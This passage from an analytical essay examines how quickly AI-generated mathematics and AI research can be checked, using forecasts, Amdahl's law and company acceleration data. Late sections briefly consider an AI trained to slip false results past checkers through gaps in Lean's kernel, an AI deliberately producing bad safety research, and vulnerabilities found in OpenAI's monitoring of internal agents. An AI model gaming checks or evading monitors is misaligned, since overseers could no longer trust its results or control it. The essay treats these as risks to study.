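| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 27 |
| 5 | More than 27, with no exact figure |

Accounting for one forgotten claim nearly doubles the forecast. With five forgotten claims, half of all the claims lack a proof, and we can no longer calculate a median from the record.

Buckmaster mentions two cases from physics that could go on the list. In quantum field theory, physicists use methods that predict experiments very accurately but still lack a rigorous foundation. In 1872, Ludwig Boltzmann wrote down his equation for how gases behave, and in 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived it rigorously from a model of colliding hard balls. Including this 152-year lag with the other five also gives a median of 16.

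Failed claims shorten the forecast if we instead ask how long it takes to reach a verdict, true or false. Simulations contradicted Alexander and Orbach's number after two years, and the first general statement of mirror symmetry failed after about one. With these two included, the median time to a verdict is five years.

Lists of problems written in advance avoid survivorship bias because the unsolved problems stay on them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* splits Hilbert's problems of 1900 into 28 parts. By August 2026, twelve had a dated solution, seven were open, and nine were disputed, partly solved or too vague to judge. An average time to solution calculated from the twelve would leave out more than half the list.

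Nobody keeps such a list of AI's failed claims. Litt counted 12 or 13 algebraic geometry preprints that mentioned the Hodge conjecture in September and October of one year. All but one were nonsense, and he thought from their style that AI had written them. He used to be able to dismiss such a paper in ten seconds, but now it took him minutes. A record built from company announcements would omit these papers.

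### How the forecast did in 2026

The best-known claims of 2026 were checked in far less than nine years. Mathematicians published their own checked version of the unit distance disproof on the day OpenAI announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that Lean had checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning. OpenAI released its theorem on the zeta function on 6 October, and by 10 October Leech and colleagues could cite someone else's rerun of the Lean proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error.

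Companies formalise their most famous results first, so these cases don't represent the rest. For example, in six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI claims that some spaces can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere but still differ from it when one does calculus on them. A single such space disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one space, but the papers claim infinitely many. The disproof was therefore formally checked with almost no lag, while the broader claim joined the backlog.

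The October release allows a rough forecast that combines the two kinds. About 156 of its 372 problems came with a complete Lean certificate, so their lag counts as zero. If the other 216 take as long as the physics predictions did, the median problem in order of lag, about the 186th, is the 30th of those 216, among the fastest seventh. The shortest physics lag was two years, so the forecast for the median problem is two years.

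That median is fragile, because formalising another 31 problems would give more than half of them a formal proof and drop it to zero, even though 185 would still lack one. It is more informative that 42% had a formal proof on the first day and that the rest might take years. Nobody has yet tested systematically whether the formal statements match the problems, though according to Xena there is no reason to expect such tests to fail.

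### A million theorems by New Year

In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made an inside-view forecast based on how fast AI was improving. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes it as an extreme view. He expected AI to prove more than 1,000 conjectures a month, with the rate growing each cycle, and at least a million by the end of the year. He also thought that by then AI would have solved about 99% of the questions mathematicians were asking in August, and that people would understand few of the answers.

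For the total to reach a million in five months, starting from 1,000 in August, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold every month. It would be more than 5,300 in September, more than 28,500 in October, and about 813,000 in December.

OpenAI's October release, the largest of the autumn, contained about 234 full solutions. Even if the total for all companies and mathematicians were ten times that, the forecast would be more than 400 times too high. The release also fully solved only 6% of the problems OpenAI posed, far below 99%. Naskręcki's starting figure of 1,000 a month was not absurd, but the forecast wrongly assumed that a growth rate seen over a few weeks would continue and even increase.

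The outside view also missed, but in the other direction, by predicting too few solutions. At the historical rate of about 1% a year, mathematicians would have solved about 17 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems in five months. One release exceeded that number by a factor of fourteen. That error is much smaller than Naskręcki's, but a university that had planned for 17 solutions would still have been badly unprepared.

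Inside views can also be too cautious. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt ventured that AI might solve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. By September 2026, AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Litt had based his forecast on the limits of the models of the time, which could not do any task that takes a person six months, and the models improved faster than he expected.

### If no class fits

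One could conclude that past surges are no use as reference classes for AI-accelerated research. The lags within each class differ by a factor of ten or more, and the most famous results of 2026 fell outside the range of almost every earlier case. In every earlier surge, people wrote the arguments, even when a computer did the calculations. Buckmaster thinks mathematics is changing faster than at any time in its history, and slower changes may be no guide to a faster one.

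This objection is largely right about the length of the wait. A forecast that ranges from five years to more than 27, depending on which reasonable choices one makes, shouldn't guide anyone's budget. But the earlier cases also show that claims waited longer when nobody had defined the terms, as with Liouville theory, or when checking them brought no credit, as with the quasithin groups. Those reasons don't depend on who wrote the proof, so it is reasonable to expect AI papers with these problems to wait longest, even if nobody can say how long.

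Numbers are more likely to come from AI's own results, and there are now many of them, but the choice of class matters here too. In First Proof's second round, referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions they read, or 44%. In the first days after its October release, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The First Proof models were older and had to submit an answer to almost every problem. OpenAI used a newer model and chose which results to publish, and nobody had yet read most of them.

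A random sample would do better than either. Specialists could draw 50 of the 216 problems without a certificate and referee the solutions. If they found no serious errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the solutions were wrong, because a 6% error rate would produce 50 clean results only about one time in twenty. At First Proof's pace, the work would take about 77 working days. The result would apply to only one model, so they would need a new sample whenever a company published a large batch of results from the next one.

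## What do the mathematical cases predict for research on AI itself?

A mathematician can check one of OpenAI's October proofs without running an experiment, but checking a claim that a new training method makes models more capable requires training models with and without it and comparing them.

### Checking without proofs

Rechecking a formal proof usually takes far less work than finding it, but the surest way to check a training run is to repeat it, which takes as much compute as the first run.

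Chance also makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 70% of all possible test questions correctly, and a new method raises that to 71%. On a 1,000-question test, chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 points. If each model gets its own random questions, the better one will score lower about three times in ten. The test would need about 17,000 questions for a one-point gain to be twice the typical error in the difference between the two scores.

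Running more experiments makes this worse. Suppose a team used to test its ten best ideas, of which three worked. AI now lets it test a hundred, but only two of the extra ninety work. The team's test passes 80% of working ideas and 5% of useless ones.

| | Ten ideas | A hundred ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 3 | 5 |
| Working ideas that pass | 2.4 | 4 |
| Useless ideas that pass | 0.35 | 4.75 |
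| Share of passes that are false | 13% | 54% |

The team runs ten times as many experiments but finds less than twice as many real improvements, and it has three times as many apparent successes to retest. This problem doesn't arise with Lean because, apart from rare kernel faults, it rejects every false theorem, however many people submit.

Statement match also has a counterpart in AI research, where a benchmark score can be correct without measuring what people think it measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a company can raise its score by training on similar tasks without making the model much more useful.

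### The part that doesn't get faster

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on checking, and AI makes the other work 20 times faster. The other 70 days shrink to 3.5, so the project takes 33.5 days and is about three times faster. Even if the other work took no time, the checking would still take 30 days, so the project could be at most about 3.3 times faster.

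In general, if a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*s*. Once the other work is fast, only faster checking helps much. If the team also halved its checking time, the project would take 18.5 days, making it 5.4 times as fast as at the start.

METR cites the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that in 2025 made one operation in the training of the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than about 5%.

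The law applies to a team that waits for each check before moving on. A team that doesn't wait can build up a backlog, as in the queueing model. Suppose one person takes 70 days to produce each result and another takes 30 days to check it. They finish about five results a year, and the checker has time to spare. If production becomes 20 times faster, 104 results arrive each year, but the checker can handle only 12. The number of results checked each year more than doubles, but the backlog grows by 92 a year.

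A backlog of unchecked results does more harm in AI research than in mathematics, because a company can build them into its next model. If each of ten changes to a training method has a 90% chance of being a real improvement, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are, and it may be hard to tell which ones aren't.

### Records that anyone can check

Some research on AI is almost as easy to check as a proof. In one public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware, and anyone can rerun the winning code. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. AI systems have made five credited contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress.

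In August METR looked at seven such histories and found no clear acceleration in any. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by 23%, but earlier contestants had made equally large gains. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. The number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows as a power of their size, and mathematicians lowered the upper bound on that exponent by 0.43 between 1969 and 1990. Since 2010 they have lowered it by only 0.0024, in six steps all made by humans.

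Checking a record takes little effort, so slow checking can't explain these results. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems, that current models may be poorly suited to them, or that companies may be keeping their best methods secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models help with building frontier language models.

METR found the opposite pattern in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

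| Software | Reported in all of 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Finding a vulnerability is a little like finding a proof, because a working attack shows that the flaw is real. But the security company VulnCheck reported that the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose by 45%.

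The gap could close, since attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw. The extra flaws could also matter less. At cURL, developers rated 12 of the 15 flaws with an AI marker as low severity, against 10 of the other 21. But the share of all cURL flaws with that rating fell from 7 of 9 in 2025 to 22 of these 36, so the project wasn't only collecting trivial reports. Maintainers may also now be repairing flaws before anyone attacks them, in which case the slow growth in attacks would be a success.

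As with the count of combinatorics papers, the number of reported flaws doesn't show how much the extra output is worth.

### What the companies' figures leave out

According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

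Code is only one input to research. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) cites an economic study in which AI led to a more than tenfold increase in the lines of code developers wrote, while the number of software releases rose far less.

Kwa (2026), at METR, tried to estimate research progress from code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding. If code and other work had to grow in step, as Amdahl's law assumes, code output could at most have doubled. Since it grew eightfold, researchers must have either changed the mix of their work or written a lot of code that adds little.

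Kwa used a standard economic formula that allows the mix of code and other work to change. With equal weights on the two, a researcher's output grows by the square root of the growth in code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. Research also needs computing power, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way. A rough rule by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt adjusts for this by raising the 2.8 to the power 0.55, which makes research overall about 1.8 times faster.

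Kwa's colleagues disagreed about how much weight the estimate deserves. One, Nate Rush, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that half of the code might have very little value. Real code output would then have grown only 2.7-fold, and the same two steps would give a speedup of 1.6 times for the researcher and 1.3 times for research as a whole. Applied to the later 45-fold figure, Kwa's method implies that research is nearly three times faster. No one has measured a speedup that large, which suggests that each extra line adds less and less value.

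Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be lower if Claude led work that nobody would otherwise have done. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value when it surveyed 349 technical workers about AI.

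METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that the combined score of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

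Few people can check this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because the details could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate is therefore another claim in the backlog. The redactions matter more because the company's public and private accounts differed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its private report to METR added that it was plausible AI had more than doubled that speed, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

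Brinsa also reports informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If the staff were right, Amdahl's law implies that about 45% of the work had not sped up at all, since models improved only twice as fast. That 45% may well include waiting for training runs. But such polls are weak evidence. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's later data suggest that AI now does speed developers up, but METR considers the data too unreliable to show by how much.

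Other companies report smaller or mixed effects. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI added that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

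Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not significantly sped up, though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026, in Chinese) quotes Google's safety report as requiring people to review changes before submission. By Amdahl's law, a step like this limits the overall speedup if AI does not make it faster.

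The same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models had begun helping to build their successors and that development was accelerating. By late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling the models' help a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it rests on an index of capability, while the later remarks included no figures. But the models changed between October and late November, so both could be right.

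All these estimates are most informative about tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts of the longest task an AI can complete 80% of the time with companies' own data. The forecast task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. Employees may give the AI messier tasks than benchmarks contain, but companies need those tasks done.

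The limit may also rise, since *s* falls if models take over some of the work that still goes at the old speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

### Is it easier to check research than to do it?

How far *s* can fall depends partly on whether AI can both produce and check research. This matters most for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some companies hope to hand much of this work to AI, but that is safe only if somebody can recognise good alignment research.

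In December 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people could evaluate alignment research done by AI because evaluation is generally easier than generation. It is easier to see who won a chess game than to play well, and easier to compare two phones than to build one. A referee spends hours on a paper that took months to write. If this holds for alignment research, people can leave the generation to AI and do the evaluation themselves.

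The same month, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single number, but no method can check, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is generally easier than generating because they think of problems such as equations, where a solution is easy to test by definition.

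The example refutes the general rule, but Leike could reply that a buyer can refuse any program that comes without a proof that it stops. The producer then has to do the work, as when mathematicians ask for a Lean proof along with a paper. But this requires a claim precise enough to prove, and the claim that a training method will keep a model honest is nowhere near that precise.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of research are harder to judge than others. Work that aims to improve a number, such as training speed, is easy to judge. Ordinary science is harder, but experts have working standards for it. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how an AI far more capable than its testers would behave, is the hardest because nobody can safely run the experiment first. Carlsmith hopes that AI will first automate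 empirical alignment research, including the development of better tools for checking, and that people could use those tools to judge the conceptual research. He treats an AI that deliberately produces bad safety research as a separate danger.

The mathematical cases include good examples for both Leike and Wentworth. In Leike's favour, the certificate for the Pythagorean triples took far less ingenuity to check than to find, and a single competing number exposed the error in the geometers' count of curves. In Wentworth's favour, checking the Kepler proof in Flyspeck took more labour than finding it. In First Proof, specialists spent about a day and a half checking each solution, which was longer than one contributor needed to solve the problem on matchings but far less than the four to five months another spent on lattices.

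Carlsmith's division explains these cases better than either general rule. Claims with exact definitions became easy to check once machines could do it, and much easier once AI took over the formalising. Checking failed when experts lacked shared definitions, as with Severi's theorems and Mochizuki's proof, and more intelligent checkers didn't help. Many questions about the safety of future AI resemble those cases.

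The mathematical cases are too encouraging in one respect. Severi and Kempe made honest mistakes, whereas an AI system trained to pass a check might try to get a false result through, and it could look for gaps like those in Lean's kernel. The monitoring of AI agents also has gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use.

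The evidence from 2026 on AI as a checker of research also fits Carlsmith's division. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, according to Udinmwen. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave models the more open-ended task of designing new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The test-design result needs a human comparison, because METR's researchers might reject most proposals from people too. The grading result already includes one, and grading arguments is close to what a checker of conceptual safety research would have to do.

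Useful checks also take time to spread. Brand had AI models review 4,800 proofs from papers and found that errors were, if anything, more common in 2025 than before. The errors included simple algebra mistakes that a model could have caught. Judging by MathArena's search for counterexamples, the share of new papers with a false theorem did not fall until the summer of 2026.

Amdahl's law predicts that safety research will fall behind research on making models more capable if a larger share of it is work that only people can judge. Suppose such work makes up 30% of capability research and 60% of safety research, and AI makes the rest of both 20 times faster. Capability research becomes 3 times faster and safety research only 1.6 times. These shares are invented, but safety research would speed up less whenever its share is larger. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned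 that AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027, and that the techniques for understanding and monitoring them might not keep up. According to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, he urged AI companies to agree on a common limit to development.
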